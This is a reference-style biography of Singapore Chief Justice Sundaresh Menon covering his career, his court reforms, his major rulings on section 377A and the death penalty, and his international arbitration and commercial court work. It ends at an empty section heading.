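# Sundaresh Menon: his legal career, his work as Chief Justice of Singapore and his views on artificial intelligence

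## How did Sundaresh Menon become Chief Justice?

Sundaresh Menon (born 26 February 1962) is a Singaporean lawyer and judge who has served as Chief Justice of Singapore since 6 November 2012. The Chief Justice heads the country's judiciary and presides over the Court of Appeal, its highest court. The President appoints the Chief Justice on the Prime Minister's advice, but can refuse. At a dinner for the bicentenary of Singapore's courts on 26 November 2026, Menon argued that the country must work with partners abroad on problems such as artificial intelligence and cross-border commercial disputes (Tham, 2026, *Chief Justice calls for greater cooperation, international support for rule of law*).

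The Prime Minister's Office (2026) announced in *Retirement of Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon and Appointment of Justice Sushil Nair* that Menon will retire on 26 February 2027, his 65th birthday. His successor, Sushil Nair, practised law for 35 years, most recently as deputy chief executive of the firm Drew & Napier, and became a judge only in April 2025. Menon had spent even less time as a judge when he became Chief Justice, with a year on a temporary appointment and then three months on the Court of Appeal. He spent nearly all the rest of his career up to 2012 as an advocate, mostly for commercial clients.

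### Private practice and a year on the bench

Menon graduated from the National University of Singapore with a first-class law degree in 1986 and joined the Singapore bar the next year. He started at the firm Shook Lin & Bok, whose senior partner was then Chan Sek Keong, whom he later succeeded as Chief Justice. In a speech many years later, Menon credited Philip Pillai, by then a High Court judge, with persuading him to go into private practice at the firm. Menon was a partner at 27, according to Bar and Bench's *Singapore Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon to retire in February 2027* (2026).

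He completed a master's degree at Harvard Law School in 1991 and joined the New York bar in 1992. That year he founded WongPartnership, now one of the largest firms in Singapore, with Wong Meng Meng and Alvin Yeo. He left in 1995 for Rajah & Tann, another big local firm, where he ran the projects and infrastructure group. In 2003 he moved to the American firm Jones Day.

The Singapore Judiciary's official biography lists Menon's fields as commercial litigation and arbitration, construction law and insolvency law. In arbitration, the parties take their dispute to a private tribunal instead of a court, and Menon both argued before tribunals and sat on them. He was also deputy chairman of the Singapore International Arbitration Centre and represented Singapore in the United Nations working group on arbitration, as Chong Yeh Woei (2013) told an audience of doctors in *Citation for Chief Justice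 Sundaresh Menon*. Arbitrations are normally confidential, so a career like this leaves less of a public record than its standing in the profession would suggest.

Menon became a Judicial Commissioner in April 2006. A Judicial Commissioner has the powers of a High Court judge but serves for a period that the President fixes, as Ang (2025) explained in *The Straits Times*. The post lets a government try out a practitioner as a judge and lets the practitioner try out the bench. The opposition Workers' Party (2019) told Parliament that judges on short terms are "not ideal", given that permanent judges have security of tenure until 65.

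Menon served for one year, until early April 2007, and issued 29 judgments. Lawyers still cite one of them, *Goh Nellie v Goh Lian Teck* (2006), on when a person may go back to court over something that a court has already dealt with. Menon separated three rules that earlier cases had tended to treat as one. First, a party may not bring the same claim twice. Second, a party may not reopen a particular issue that a court has decided, even as part of a different claim. Third, a court may stop a party from raising a point that the party should have raised in the earlier case, even if no court has ruled on that point.

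*Lee Hsien Loong v Review Publishing* (2007) had a much higher profile. Lee, then Prime Minister, was suing the publisher of the *Far Eastern Economic Review*, a Hong Kong magazine, over an article he said was defamatory. The publisher objected that Lee had not validly served the court papers on it in Hong Kong. Menon rejected the objection, so the suit could go ahead in Singapore. He did not have to decide whether the article was defamatory.

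He then returned to Rajah & Tann. In January 2008 he became Senior Counsel, a title for leading advocates comparable to King's Counsel in England. He became the firm's managing partner in August 2009.

### Attorney-General, 2010 to 2012

He ran the firm for little more than a year. In March 2010 the Prime Minister's Office (2010), in *Appointment of Attorney-General (Mar 2010)*, named him the next Attorney-General, for two years "in the first instance". He took up the post on 1 October, after clearing his other commitments.

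The Attorney-General of Singapore is the government's chief legal adviser and also the public prosecutor, who decides whom to charge and with what. As prosecutor, he is supposed to be independent of the government, and the Constitution lets him start, conduct or drop any criminal case at his own discretion. His department, the Attorney-General's Chambers, had about 211 legal officers and 212 other staff at the end of 2011, according to its *Annual Report 2010*.

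His clearest mark on the department was a new division for financial crime. His predecessor, the law professor Walter Woon, had begun splitting a very large prosecution division into one unit for serious crimes and another for lesser offences, according to the Attorney-General's Chambers' *Overview of AGC's History*. Since 2000, a directorate within the older division had handled financial cases. In *Opening of Legal Year 2011* (2011), his first annual address to the judges as Attorney-General, Menon announced a third unit, the Economic Crimes and Governance Division. He argued that financial crime had become transnational and technically sophisticated, and that Singapore's economy depended on public confidence in its financial sector. The division also took on corruption, contempt of court and judicial review arising from criminal cases, and kept an office inside the police's Commercial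 Affairs Department.

In October 2014 the Chambers turned the division Menon had added into the Financial and Technology Crime Division and merged the other two crime divisions back into one, according to the Attorney-General's Chambers' *AGC Media Statement* (2014). The merger undid Woon's split.

Training was his other priority. In his foreword to the annual report, he called it the "single most important and cost-effective way" to improve the department's work. Each officer got a training plan, prosecutors took a structured course in advocacy, and the department generally aimed to have new officers run a trial within one to two years of joining. Menon wrote that applications to join had reached record levels, though he gave no figures.

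He also tried to build ties with defence lawyers. After informal meetings with criminal lawyers, he told the judges that criminal practice was under-appreciated and was struggling to attract young people. Most criminal lawyers came from small practices, and 746 of Singapore's 790 law firms had ten lawyers or fewer. The meetings produced plans for a joint code of practice for criminal cases, and Menon suggested a regular conference on criminal law. Prosecutors and defence lawyers set up joint sub-committees to work on these ideas.

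A new Criminal Procedure Code, a project of the Ministry of Law and many others, was essentially finished when Menon arrived and came into force on 2 January 2011. For certain offences, it required prosecution and defence to give each other statements and documents before trial. Menon expected this requirement to apply to as many as 8,000 cases a year. He also told the judges that 88% of the 1,483 cases in a scheme for early talks between prosecution and defence had ended without a trial, but those cases ran from March 2009 to October 2010, so almost all of them came before his time. He took a smaller step himself by directing that the government's free website of statutes should in due course also carry subsidiary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers and agencies make under an Act.

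### The argument over charging decisions

The public controversy of his term was about how prosecutors choose charges. It peaked with the case of Ramalingam Ravinthran, who faced a capital drug charge while his co-accused faced a non-capital one. The opposition member of parliament Pritam Singh said in *COS 2012 Debates* (2012) that both men had committed the same offence. The death penalty was then mandatory for trafficking drugs above a set quantity, so the prosecutor's choice of charge could determine whether a convicted man was executed. Ramalingam challenged that choice and lost. In January 2012 the Court of Appeal accepted the Attorney-General's position that he has no general duty to disclose his reasons for a prosecution decision.

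About ten days later, the Chambers took the unusual step of explaining itself, in *The Exercise of Prosecutorial Discretion* (2012). The statement was issued in the department's name, but Menon was responsible for the policy it defended. According to the statement, at least two officers considered every charge, with at least one separate review at a higher level. Capital cases went through several reviews, including one by the Attorney-General personally. Two offenders whose cases looked alike from outside might still face different charges because the evidence against one was weaker, or because one had cooperated with investigators or was mentally or physically ill.

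Prosecutors had internal guidelines to keep such decisions consistent, but the Chambers argued against publishing them. It said that vague guidelines would constrain nobody and consistency would suffer, while specific ones would show offenders which crimes prosecutors tended to go easy on, and people might commit more of those. The Chambers expected that giving reasons case by case would lead to a stream of court challenges and long delays, and pointed out that some decisions rest on intelligence it could not reveal. It was willing to consider brief reasons where a case raised a question of public importance.

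The dilemma has some force as an argument against publishing a full rulebook, but much less against explaining a decision to a man who may hang for it. On that point, the Chambers had to fall back on arguments about delay and secrecy. The Chambers also stressed that courts can overturn an arbitrary or biased charging decision. That is true, but an accused person who does not know the reasons for a decision will struggle to show that they were bad.

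Singh told Parliament that the public had split into two fairly clear camps, one of which wanted the Attorney-General to explain how he used his discretion. The disagreement continued after Menon left. His successor, Steven Chong, devoted a lecture to the publication of guidelines, which the Attorney-General's Chambers (2013) released, and said that the topic had "generated much debate over the past year".

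Two other cases from these years related to the death penalty. Alan Shadrake, who wrote *Once a Jolly Hangman*, a book about executions in Singapore, was sentenced to six weeks in prison and fined S$20,000 for contempt of court. The Court of Appeal upheld the sentence and endorsed a test of whether a statement poses a "real risk" of undermining public confidence in the administration of justice. Yong Vui Kong, who had been under sentence of death for drug trafficking since 2008, challenged the legality of the clemency process after failing to have the mandatory death penalty declared unconstitutional, and lost again. Both proceedings began before Menon became Attorney-General, and whoever holds that post is a party to such cases. Little can be inferred from them about his own judgement, except that he did not change course.

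### The two appointments of 2012

At the end of May 2012 the government announced that Menon would leave to become a judge of the Court of Appeal. Steven Chong, then a High Court judge, would replace him. Menon stepped down on 24 June, a week short of 21 months in the post and some three months before his two years were up. (Earlier that month he had given the keynote address at an international arbitration congress in Singapore.)

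*Today* reported on 1 June that lawyers were divided over the move and the implications of shorter tenures for Attorneys-General. The Attorney-General's Chambers' *Attorneys-General of Singapore* shows that tenures became much shorter after 2006. Tan Boon Teik held the office from 1969 to 1992, after nearly two years as acting Attorney-General, and Chan Sek Keong held it from 1992 to 2006. Chao Hick Tin and Woon then served two years each, Menon less than two, and Chong two.

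The worry about a short term is that the Attorney-General is meant to prosecute independently of the government but depends on it for a renewal or another post. The Workers' Party made a similar argument in *Attorney-General's Chambers Committee of Supply 2020* (2020). It said the Constitution had at first envisaged an Attorney-General who stayed until the age of 60, and it asked for a minimum term. But short terms make it possible to recruit people who would not give up a career for good. Woon, for example, went back to his law faculty when his two years ended. The government announced the length of Menon's term when it appointed him, but not that he would leave early to become a judge.

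Menon joined the Court of Appeal on 1 August 2012. Four weeks later, on 29 August, the Prime Minister's Office named him to succeed Chief Justice Chan Sek Keong, who was about to turn 75 (*Retirement of Chief Justice Chan Sek Keong*, 2012). Sim (2012) reported in *Chief Justice Chan Sek Keong to retire, successor named* that many had seen Menon as a front-runner, but that the speed of the appointment surprised some people. The law professor Thio Li-ann told Sim that she was surprised at how short his time as Attorney-General had been, but she thought him "an excellent choice", based on the judgments she had read and her limited dealings with him. Lee Eng Beng praised him more warmly, but Lee was managing partner of Rajah & Tann, the firm that Menon had led until two years before.

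Eugene Tan, a law academic and nominated member of parliament, observed that the two previous Chief Justices had served for fixed periods because both were past the normal retirement age of 65. Menon would be the first since 1990 with security of tenure, and Tan expected him to lead the judiciary for the next 15 years, an estimate that was off by a matter of months. Menon took office on 6 November 2012, aged 50. He was the first Chief Justice born in Singapore and the second, after Chan, to have been Attorney-General.

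## What has he changed as Chief Justice, and what has been criticised?

Most of Menon's changes as Chief Justice follow from his view that courts have both an adjudicative role, which is to decide cases, and a systemic role, which is to run a justice system that people can reach and use. He set out the argument in *The Role of the Courts in Our Society* (2023), a speech that opened a series of public talks by Singapore's judges.

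### The systemic role of the courts

Menon starts from a remark by Alexander Hamilton, one of the American founders, that judges have "neither force nor will, but merely judgment". A court therefore depends on people accepting its rulings, including the people who lose. Menon thinks that inequality, disinformation and a general loss of trust in public institutions threaten this acceptance. He argues that judges, though they have no mandate to reduce inequality, must try to keep cost and complexity from shutting people out of court, because people will not trust a system that only the well-off can use.

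This is more pressing now that many people come to court without a lawyer. In *Reimagining the Rule of Law* (2024), Menon attributed this to the cost of lawyers, to tribunals that limit their involvement, and to people's growing confidence that they can manage alone. He concluded that procedure should fit the dispute. He called it a fallacy that justice always requires an exhaustive search for the truth, and said a small civil claim does not warrant the effort of a criminal trial. This means deciding some small cases on less evidence so that more people can afford to bring them.

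It is harder to show that reforms of this kind produce trust, because Singaporeans trusted their legal system before most of the reforms began. In *Judicial Excellence in a Challenging World* (2024), Menon cited a 2015 government survey in which 92% of respondents had trust and confidence in the legal system, and a later study in which 82% had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the courts. He told The Star in *Truth decay, echo chambers a challenge for Singapore courts* (2026) that surveys of court users also suggest people generally leave feeling they had a fair hearing. The survey questions differ, so the figures show that trust is high but not whether it has changed.

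### Family courts and therapeutic justice

The Family Justice Courts opened in 2014. Ordinary litigation suits family disputes badly because it can encourage "settling old scores" and sets parents against each other when they still have to raise their children together. Under Menon, the family courts adopted therapeutic justice, an approach that addresses both the legal dispute and the human problem behind it. It aims to help families repair relationships and plan ahead.

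It took some years to turn this philosophy into a standard way of handling cases. The courts launched their model in October 2024, and Menon explained how it works in his *Response delivered at the Opening of The Legal Year 2026* (2026). Since March 2025, a team of three has managed every case that goes to a hearing with a dispute about children, as well as very bitter cases without children. The team consists of a mediation judge, a hearing judge and a court family specialist with counselling skills. Having two judges means parents can speak more freely in mediation, because the judge listening will not rule on their case.

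The courts have extended the approach to young people in the Youth Court. In August 2025 they started a scheme with the Ministry of Education to help persistent absentees return to school. Lawyers can easily undo this work by handling cases adversarially, so a sub-committee designed a specialist accreditation for family lawyers. Applications were due to open in early 2026.

Menon gave no figures on whether families now settle sooner or come back to court less often. Therapeutic justice also has a drawback that such figures would not measure, since it tends to avoid saying who was in the wrong, and a spouse with a real grievance may want a judge to say so.

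### Judges, appeals and access to the courts

The Singapore Judicial College, which turned ten in 2025, trains judges throughout their careers. Menon reasons that judges increasingly need to understand fields such as technology and forensic science, which change too fast for anyone to learn just once. The college worked with 85 experts in 2025. It has also begun a study of judges' well-being.

The Appellate Division of the High Court was created in 2021 to speed up appeals, and it hears many civil appeals in place of the Court of Appeal. In July 2026, the Prime Minister's Office said the division had helped the courts hear and resolve appeals more efficiently, but again gave no figures.

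Most of the changes to improve access to justice have been small and practical. Since 2014 the Magistrates' Courts have offered a simplified procedure for civil claims, which drops the costly exchange of documents and steers people towards mediation. The District Courts began offering it in December 2023 for cases where both sides agree. New court rules in 2022 replaced much of the legal jargon with ordinary language. In 2024 the High Court added an "Express Track" for civil cases that need no more than four days of trial.

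In 2023 Menon's judiciary set up an Access to Justice Programme Office to do this kind of work full time. One of its first products was an online questionnaire that asks people about their situation and directs them to the right information on the courts' website. More recently, the courts have produced a guide to preparing documents for trial and a series of animated videos on the stages of a civil case. (The Small Claims Tribunals, where most people have no lawyer, have also introduced AI tools.)

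The office had completed 14 projects by late 2024 and 40 by January 2026, when Menon said around 4,000 people were benefiting each month, or about 48,000 a year. As a rough comparison, the State Courts, where most people encounter the justice system, disposed of 173,454 cases in 2023. The office therefore reaches many people, but probably still a minority of those who could use its help. Menon's figure counts people who used a service, which is easier to measure than whether they presented their case any better.

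The government's tribute says that Menon "established" the Appellate Division, but in his own statement on retiring he listed it among the reforms that would have been impossible without the government. He also listed the Family Justice Courts and the Singapore International Commercial Court, which hears cross-border business disputes. These reforms required legislation, and in some cases constitutional amendments or a treaty. His list does not include the Judicial College, the access office or the family court teams. These seem to be changes that a Chief Justice can make largely with his own staff, so they are probably a better guide to his priorities.

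### Keeping young lawyers in practice

About 60% of new lawyers who answered a survey at admission ceremonies in 2024 and 2025 said they were likely to leave legal practice within five years. People's plans at the start of a career are a poor guide to what they will do, but data from the Singapore Academy of Law, the professional body of which Menon is president, suggest that more lawyers are moving to in-house jobs at companies two to four years after qualifying. Menon worries that young lawyers may no longer see practice as a viable long-term career, though he does not regard such moves as a problem in themselves.

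He blames clients' expectations of faster answers and better work, firms' increased focus on revenue, and remote working, which has reduced contact between junior and senior lawyers. He also says litigation has become so complex and expensive that juniors get fewer chances to argue in court. Menon warned older lawyers not to treat young colleagues' stress "as a sign of fragility".

Menon has had to explain why these lawyers' careers concern him as Chief Justice, since he does not employ them. He argues that people need lawyers to use the law in all but the simplest matters, so a shortage of experienced lawyers would also reduce access to justice. He and the Minister for Law jointly lead a committee on the future of the profession, with members from the judiciary, the Attorney-General's Chambers, the Law Society, companies' legal departments and the universities, among others. Young advocates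 also assist the High Court on difficult points of law, under a scheme he is extending to appeals.

At the Legal Profession Symposium in July 2026, Menon proposed steps on billable hours, workplace culture, mentoring and the responsible use of AI, according to Human Resources Online's *Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon calls for deeper focus on sustainable legal careers* (2026). Billing may be the hardest of these to change, because a firm that charges by the hour earns more when its lawyers work longer. Menon can urge firms to charge differently but has no obvious way to make them do so.

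### The challenge to section 377A

Menon needed the government's support for many of his reforms, and he also presided over cases against it. The most prominent was *Tan Seng Kee v Attorney-General*, on section 377A of the Penal Code. Under this 1938 provision, a man could be imprisoned for up to two years for "gross indecency" with another man, even in private. Parliament debated the provision in 2007 and kept it, but the Prime Minister promised that the government would not proactively enforce it. In 2018 the Attorney-General added that, other things being equal, prosecuting consenting adults for what they did in private would not be in the public interest.

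Three gay men asked the courts to strike down section 377A: a disc jockey, a former director of a counselling organisation, and a doctor, Tan Seng Kee. The first two went to court in 2018 and Tan in 2019, according to Human Dignity Trust's *Case Digest of Tan Seng Kee And Others v Attorney General* (2022). Between them, they argued that the section violated the constitutional guarantees of personal liberty, equality and free expression. Menon wrote the judgment for the five-judge panel of the Singapore Court of Appeal in *Tan Seng Kee v Attorney-General and other appeals* (2022).

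The court dismissed the appeals but gave the men much of what they wanted in practice. It reasoned that the political promise of 2007 and the Attorney-General's statements had created a legitimate expectation that nobody would enforce section 377A, so the whole provision was unenforceable. The men therefore faced no real threat of prosecution and had no standing to challenge it.

The court still discussed the constitutional arguments, and held that the right to life and personal liberty does not include a right to express one's sexual identity. It left open whether section 377A violated the right to equality. A law in Singapore may generally treat groups differently if the distinction is rationally related to the law's purpose, and the court remarked that section 377A could fail on one way of applying this test. The remark was not binding, but the IACL-AIDC Blog's *Singapore’s Law Banning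 “Gross Indecency” Between Men* pointed out that if a later Attorney-General changed the policy, any man under a real threat of prosecution could bring a new challenge and rely on the remark.

The Attorney-General advised the government that it faced a significant risk of losing a future case over Section 377A. After consulting the groups concerned, the government decided to repeal the law, and the repeal took effect in January 2023. Parliament also amended the Constitution to protect the definition of marriage from court challenges.

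Menon's predecessor, Chan, was the most notable critic of the judgment. *Equal Justice and the Prosecutorial Power* (Chan, 2022) argued that the court had no convincing basis for not deciding the main question, whether section 377A was constitutional. The court had addressed prosecution policy instead of answering the men's question about whether the state could make them criminals.

Menon's defence is that courts produce winners and losers, while politics can find a compromise. His main example is *Roe v Wade*, the 1973 ruling in which the US Supreme Court recognised a right to abortion. American states had been moving towards more liberal abortion laws, and Menon says the ruling provoked a backlash and half a century of conflict. In September 2026 he added that a change won in court can leave the losing side feeling excluded and so discredit the cause (Tham, 2026, *Rule of law must adapt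 as society’s values, circumstances evolve*).

One American example does not establish a rule. The three men pointed to India, whose Supreme Court had decriminalised gay sex in 2018. Menon replied in his judgment that no other country was known to have a political compromise like Singapore's. That is a reason to treat Singapore differently from India, but it also weakens the comparison with America.

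Chan's objection is strongest on the equality remarks. Menon has said that the ruling on enforcement was enough to decide the case, but the court analysed the Constitution anyway. If the judges could analyse the constitutional question, it is not obvious why they could not answer it. Perhaps the best reply is that leaving it open gave the government a reason to act and time to consult people first. This worked in that the law was repealed within a year. But the men could not have known in February 2022 that it would be, and the repeal came with an amendment that closed off another route through the courts.

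### Rulings that lead to legislation

Menon returned to the case on 25 November 2026, in a keynote speech at a conference on the rule of law. Chua (2026), in *Judicial decision may prompt legislative action*, reported that Menon described a "constitutional dialogue" in which a court decides a legal question and the government or Parliament then responds within its own powers. On this view, a judgment can lead to a new law without the judges having acted politically.

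His other example concerned Tan Seet Eng, a businessman whom the government accused of leading a global match-fixing syndicate and detained without trial in 2013. The Court of Appeal set the detention order aside because the law allowed detention only for acts that did harm in Singapore, and the minister's grounds had not shown such harm. The government then detained Tan again under a better-drafted order. But the Ministry of Home Affairs also reviewed its other detentions and released three people without a court ordering it to.

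This is good evidence that rulings against the government affect more than the case at hand. Menon has also cited a decision that let a gay man adopt his biological son, born to a surrogate mother in the United States. The court gave weight to the public policy against same-sex families, but the statute required it to put the child's welfare first.

The government also responds to the courts. In September 2026 the High Court gave four young scam offenders probation instead of reformative training, a form of detention for young offenders. On 3 November the government introduced a bill to make jail or reformative training the default for such offenders. The day after Menon's speech, Senior Minister K Shanmugam said the government must respect rulings it disagrees with and seek any change through Parliament, according to CNA's *Government, parliament and judiciary must have mutual respect and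 not overreach* (2026).

Menon and Shanmugam thus agree on the procedure. Their agreement affects the balance of power less than it might elsewhere, because one party has long held more than two-thirds of the seats in Singapore's Parliament, enough to amend the Constitution. The courts can make the government explain itself and change the law openly, but they can rarely stop a determined government for long.

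### Nagaenthran and the death penalty

The execution of Nagaenthran K Dharmalingam, a Malaysian, drew international criticism. Officers had caught him at the border in April 2009 with 42.72 grams of heroin strapped to his thigh, and a court sentenced him to death in November 2010. Years later, his lawyers told the courts that his mental faculties had deteriorated. They sought a judicial review to prevent the execution and a stay while independent psychiatrists assessed him, according to Legal Wires, a website that summarises cases.

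A panel led by Menon rejected Nagaenthran's case in March 2022. *Abuse of process, weak evidence* (Mohanakrishnan, 2022) reports that the judges found the evidence weak and noted that the two psychiatrists whose reports his lawyers relied on had neither examined him nor seen his medical records. The judges also held that the proceedings were an abuse of process, meant to delay a sentence that was already final.

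Critics could answer that the court faulted the prisoner for lacking evidence while declining to order the independent assessment he had asked for. A psychiatrist had measured his IQ at 69, and human rights groups and United Nations experts made the more basic argument that international law forbids executing people with intellectual disabilities. Singapore's courts had earlier rejected the argument that his mental condition substantially reduced his responsibility for the crime.

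Two days before the execution date, Nagaenthran and his mother applied again. This time they alleged bias, because Menon had been Attorney-General for part of the prosecution. He had taken office well after the arrest and only about a month before the death sentence. Three other judges heard the application and called it "devoid of merit", according to Azhar (2022), in *Nagaenthran’s last-ditch appeal calculated attempt to halt execution*. Singapore hanged Nagaenthran the next day, 27 April 2022. A month later, a panel that included Menon ordered two of Nagaenthran's lawyers to pay $20,000 in costs personally, as summarised in Legal Wires' *Nagaenthran a/l K Dharmalingam v Attorney-General and another matter*.

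Menon holds that Parliament decides whether to have the death penalty itself and courts decide whether the law allows it in a given case, so opponents should take their case to Parliament. His court has sometimes intervened on procedure. In 2020 it let a prisoner seek judicial review because the state had scheduled his execution ahead of others sentenced before him. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong has defended the system on similar lines, pointing out that the Court of Appeal reviews every death sentence even if the prisoner does not appeal, according to The Online Citizen's *Lawrence Wong calls on youth to adapt rule of law* (2026).

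These safeguards depend on prisoners having good lawyers, and personal costs orders may make lawyers more reluctant to bring late challenges. People facing capital charges can get free counsel through a scheme staffed by volunteers. In January 2026 Menon ordered the first review in about five years of how the scheme appoints them and who is eligible, to make sure it keeps attracting capable lawyers.

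## What has he done outside Singapore, and how has he been honoured?

Menon's work abroad grew out of his practice in arbitration, including his roles at the Singapore International Arbitration Centre and in the United Nations working group. As Attorney-General, he conceived the Singapore International Arbitration Academy, an intensive course for government and private lawyers. His successor, Chong (2012), credited him with the idea in *Keynote Address* when the academy opened in November 2012.

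### The 2012 address on arbitration

On 11 June 2012, two weeks before he stepped down as Attorney-General, Menon gave the keynote address, *International Arbitration*, at the Singapore congress of the International Council for Commercial Arbitration (ICCA), a worldwide body of arbitration specialists. He told the delegates that they were living in a golden age. New cases at Singapore's arbitration centre had risen from 58 in 2000 to 198 in 2010, and courts in many countries had largely stopped second-guessing arbitrators. He spent most of the speech, however, on the profession's problems.

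Arbitration was once a quick and cheap alternative to court. But the loser cannot appeal, so each side pays for the most sought-after lawyers and arbitrators, and arbitrators let the parties argue every conceivable point. Claims for legal costs in a large case could reach $20 million to $40 million.

Menon also worried about arbitrators' incentives, because they earn their living from appointments and each side often picks one member of the tribunal. He cited research showing that nearly all dissenting opinions came from the arbitrator picked by the losing side. If appointments made no difference, the winner's pick should dissent about as often, even though dissents usually favour the loser. Menon accepted that critics who considered arbitrators always biased were overstating their case.

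His most political point was about investor-state arbitration, in which a foreign investor uses a treaty to bring a claim against a government before a private tribunal. Menon said that a small group of commercial lawyers, mainly from Europe and the United States, was ruling on public policy with little accountability, and that this could constrain governments to a degree "perhaps not seen since the colonial era". After Argentina let its currency fall during an economic crisis, investors brought more than 30 claims for an estimated $17 billion, as much as the national government's annual budget. Tobacco companies were using such treaties to fight packaging laws in Australia and Uruguay.

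Menon proposed a code of conduct for arbitrators and an international accreditation system. Arbitration centres would handle complaints and impose penalties, and a public database would show how often an arbitrator had ruled for the side that appointed them. He also wanted more arbitrators from developing countries, and asked the profession to consider a system of appeals. Relying on the arbitration centres is the weak point, because he had just said that their members are slow to condemn one another. He suggested that the centres could review each other's rules, but the profession would still be regulating itself.

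ICCA later described the address as "much-discussed". Menon sat on ICCA's Governing Board from 2012 to 2020. In August 2026 the Singapore government bid to host a permanent tribunal for investor-state disputes (Lum, 2026, *Singapore will bid to host international tribunal for investor-state disputes*). Its members would be independent and elected, which would deal with Menon's objection to parties picking their own judges. However, the bid is the government's, not Menon's, and others had been making similar criticisms since before 2012.

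### The Singapore International Commercial Court

The Singapore International Commercial Court (SICC), which opened in 2015, offers businesses some of the attractions of arbitration inside a court. Shanmugam (2014) took the bill for it through Parliament with his *Second Reading Speech by Minister for Law, K Shanmugam*. In *Dispute Resolution at the Intersection of Domestic and Transnational Justice Systems*, Menon (2023) argued that there is nothing natural or inevitable about sending major Asian disputes to London or New York. He said that Singapore's own courts also benefit from the expertise of the SICC's foreign judges.

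These judges sit alongside Singaporean ones and come from common law and civil law countries. They include Sir Vivian Ramsey, who was in charge of England's Technology and Construction Court, and Christopher Sontchi, a former chief bankruptcy judge in Delaware. In Singapore Courts' *New Publication Charts the Singapore International Commercial Court's Decade of Innovation* (2025), Menon described this mixed bench as the court's defining feature.

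A case can reach the SICC if the parties agree to bring it there or the High Court transfers it. In both cases the dispute must be international and commercial, according to PR Newswire's *Enhancing Singapore's Offerings as an International Dispute Resolution Hub*. The case then follows one of three procedures, one of which resembles arbitration, and the judge can adapt that procedure further. If the dispute has no substantial connection with Singapore, registered foreign lawyers may argue it. More than 90 had registered by May 2023. Unlike an arbitral tribunal, the court publishes its judgments, allows appeals and can bring third parties into a case.

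Some of its procedures apply Menon's view that the process should fit the dispute. A construction case, for example, may include a few large claims and many small ones. The parties can agree to fight only over the large claims and settle the small ones by formula. A contractor who recovers 60% of the large claims would get 60% of the small ones without presenting evidence on them.

The court took two cases in 2015 and 28 in 2024, according to *Singapore's international commercial court eyes bigger role in global disputes* (Oh, 2025). Parties filed 18 of the 28 directly, and the High Court transferred the other 10. Direct filings outnumbered transfers for the first time that year, which is probably a better sign of demand than the total. The court is still small compared with the Singapore International Arbitration Centre, which had 469 cases in 2021. But about 30% of the SICC's cases concern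 international arbitrations, so the two are not simply rivals. The court also approves debt restructurings. In 2024 it took 15 days to approve a plan covering US$300 million of bonds issued by a Vietnamese property developer.

Menon wrote the majority judgment in an appeal from the SICC, *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). A software fault at a cryptocurrency exchange had caused trades at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange reversed them. The majority held that the exchange had broken its contract. Jonathan Mance, a former deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, disagreed about how the law on mistakes applies when computer programs do the trading. Menon regards this kind of disagreement as a benefit of having foreign judges. Within two months, a New Zealand court cited the case on a different question, whether cryptocurrency is property.

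### Appeals from Bahrain

Bahrain has since set up a court on the Singapore model. Menon led a delegation there in May 2023, and the two governments signed a treaty the following March, according to the Ministry of Law's *Singapore and Bahrain Sign Bilateral Treaty on Appeals* (2024). The treaty provided for a Bahrain International Commercial Court and a body in Singapore to hear appeals from it. Menon gave a lecture at the court's launch on 5 November 2025, according to Singapore Courts' *Singapore and Bahrain Partnership Enhances Trust and Neutrality for International Commercial Disputes* (2025). The court's president, Jan Paulsson, was president of ICCA when Menon addressed its congress in 2012.

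By default, the appeals go to the International Committee of the SICC, but the parties can agree on an appeal body in Bahrain instead, according to Al Tamimi's *Launch of the New Bahraini International Commercial Court*. They can also choose to treat the first judgment as final, with a narrow exception for invalid judgments or procedures, as Daily Jus' *Cross Border Appeals the BICC SICC Model* (2025) explains. The Chief Justice of Singapore is president of the committee. Its other members are Singapore's senior judges, the SICC's foreign judges and temporary members from the Bahrain court. Nobody can appeal against its decision.

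The committee meets in Singapore and can use the Supreme Court's facilities, but it is not legally a Singapore court. Singapore treats its rulings as Bahraini judgments when enforcing them. Yip (2025), in *The International Committee of the Singapore International Commercial Court*, thinks this separate status makes the committee more truly international.

It may also make its rulings harder to enforce elsewhere. In a comment under Yip's article, a reader asked whether the committee would count as a court under the 2019 Hague Judgments Convention, a treaty on enforcing judgments abroad. Adeline Chong, who had posted the article, presumed it would not be a Singapore court under the treaty, even if Singapore joined. The winner of an appeal could instead present the ruling as a Bahraini judgment, but a court in a third country would have to accept that a panel in Singapore can issue one.

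### A transnational system of commercial justice

Menon sees these courts as part of what he calls a transnational system of commercial justice, an idea he explained to an audience in Bahrain in *The Transnational System of Commercial Justice* (2023). The system consists of the courts, arbitration centres and mediation bodies that deal with international business disputes, and the treaties, statutes, rulings and model laws they rely on.

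Companies from different countries can choose any of these routes, and each route has a treaty to help them enforce the result abroad. The New York Convention of 1958 covers arbitral awards and has more than 170 parties. The Hague Choice of Court Convention covers judgments from a court that the companies have agreed to use, and the Singapore Convention covers settlements they reach through mediation.

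In Menon's account, commercial courts supervise the system by deciding whether a dispute belongs in arbitration and whether an award should stand. In *Tomolugen* (2015), some of the parties had agreed to arbitrate and others had not. Singapore's Court of Appeal held that a judge should normally send a dispute to arbitration if an arbitration agreement appears at first sight to cover it. It then paused the remaining claims so that a court and a tribunal would not work on overlapping questions at the same time.

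In a later case, *China Machine v Jaguar Energy* (2020), the losing side complained that the arbitrators had treated it unfairly. The court asked whether they had acted within the range of what a reasonable and fair-minded tribunal might have done. Menon was concerned that arbitrators who fear such complaints let the parties waste time. The test protects competent arbitrators but leaves users with less help from the courts when a tribunal is mediocre, so the regulation he proposed in 2012 becomes more important.

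Courts can also work directly with each other. When the telecommunications group Nortel collapsed, judges in Ontario and Delaware had to divide US$7.3 billion among its companies. They held a 24-day joint trial by video and issued consistent rulings on the same day. The Judicial Insolvency Network, a group of courts that handle cross-border insolvencies, has published guidelines for this kind of cooperation. By 2023, courts in Singapore and New York had used them in three cases.

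Menon himself raised the objection that, with no central authority, this may be just a loose collection of institutions and rules. He replied that the rules are converging, that they discourage people from fighting the same case twice, and that the institutions keep working together to improve them. He conceded that commercial law itself has converged less than procedure, and that some courts still guard their own jurisdiction.

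The rules against fighting a case twice are good evidence for his view, because they make a decision in one country count in another. Convergence is weaker evidence, because countries may copy each other's rules to compete for the same disputes, and Menon encourages them to compete. He spent part of the lecture on how a country can become a "nodal jurisdiction", one of the few places that attract a large share of the world's commercial cases.

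### Work with other judiciaries

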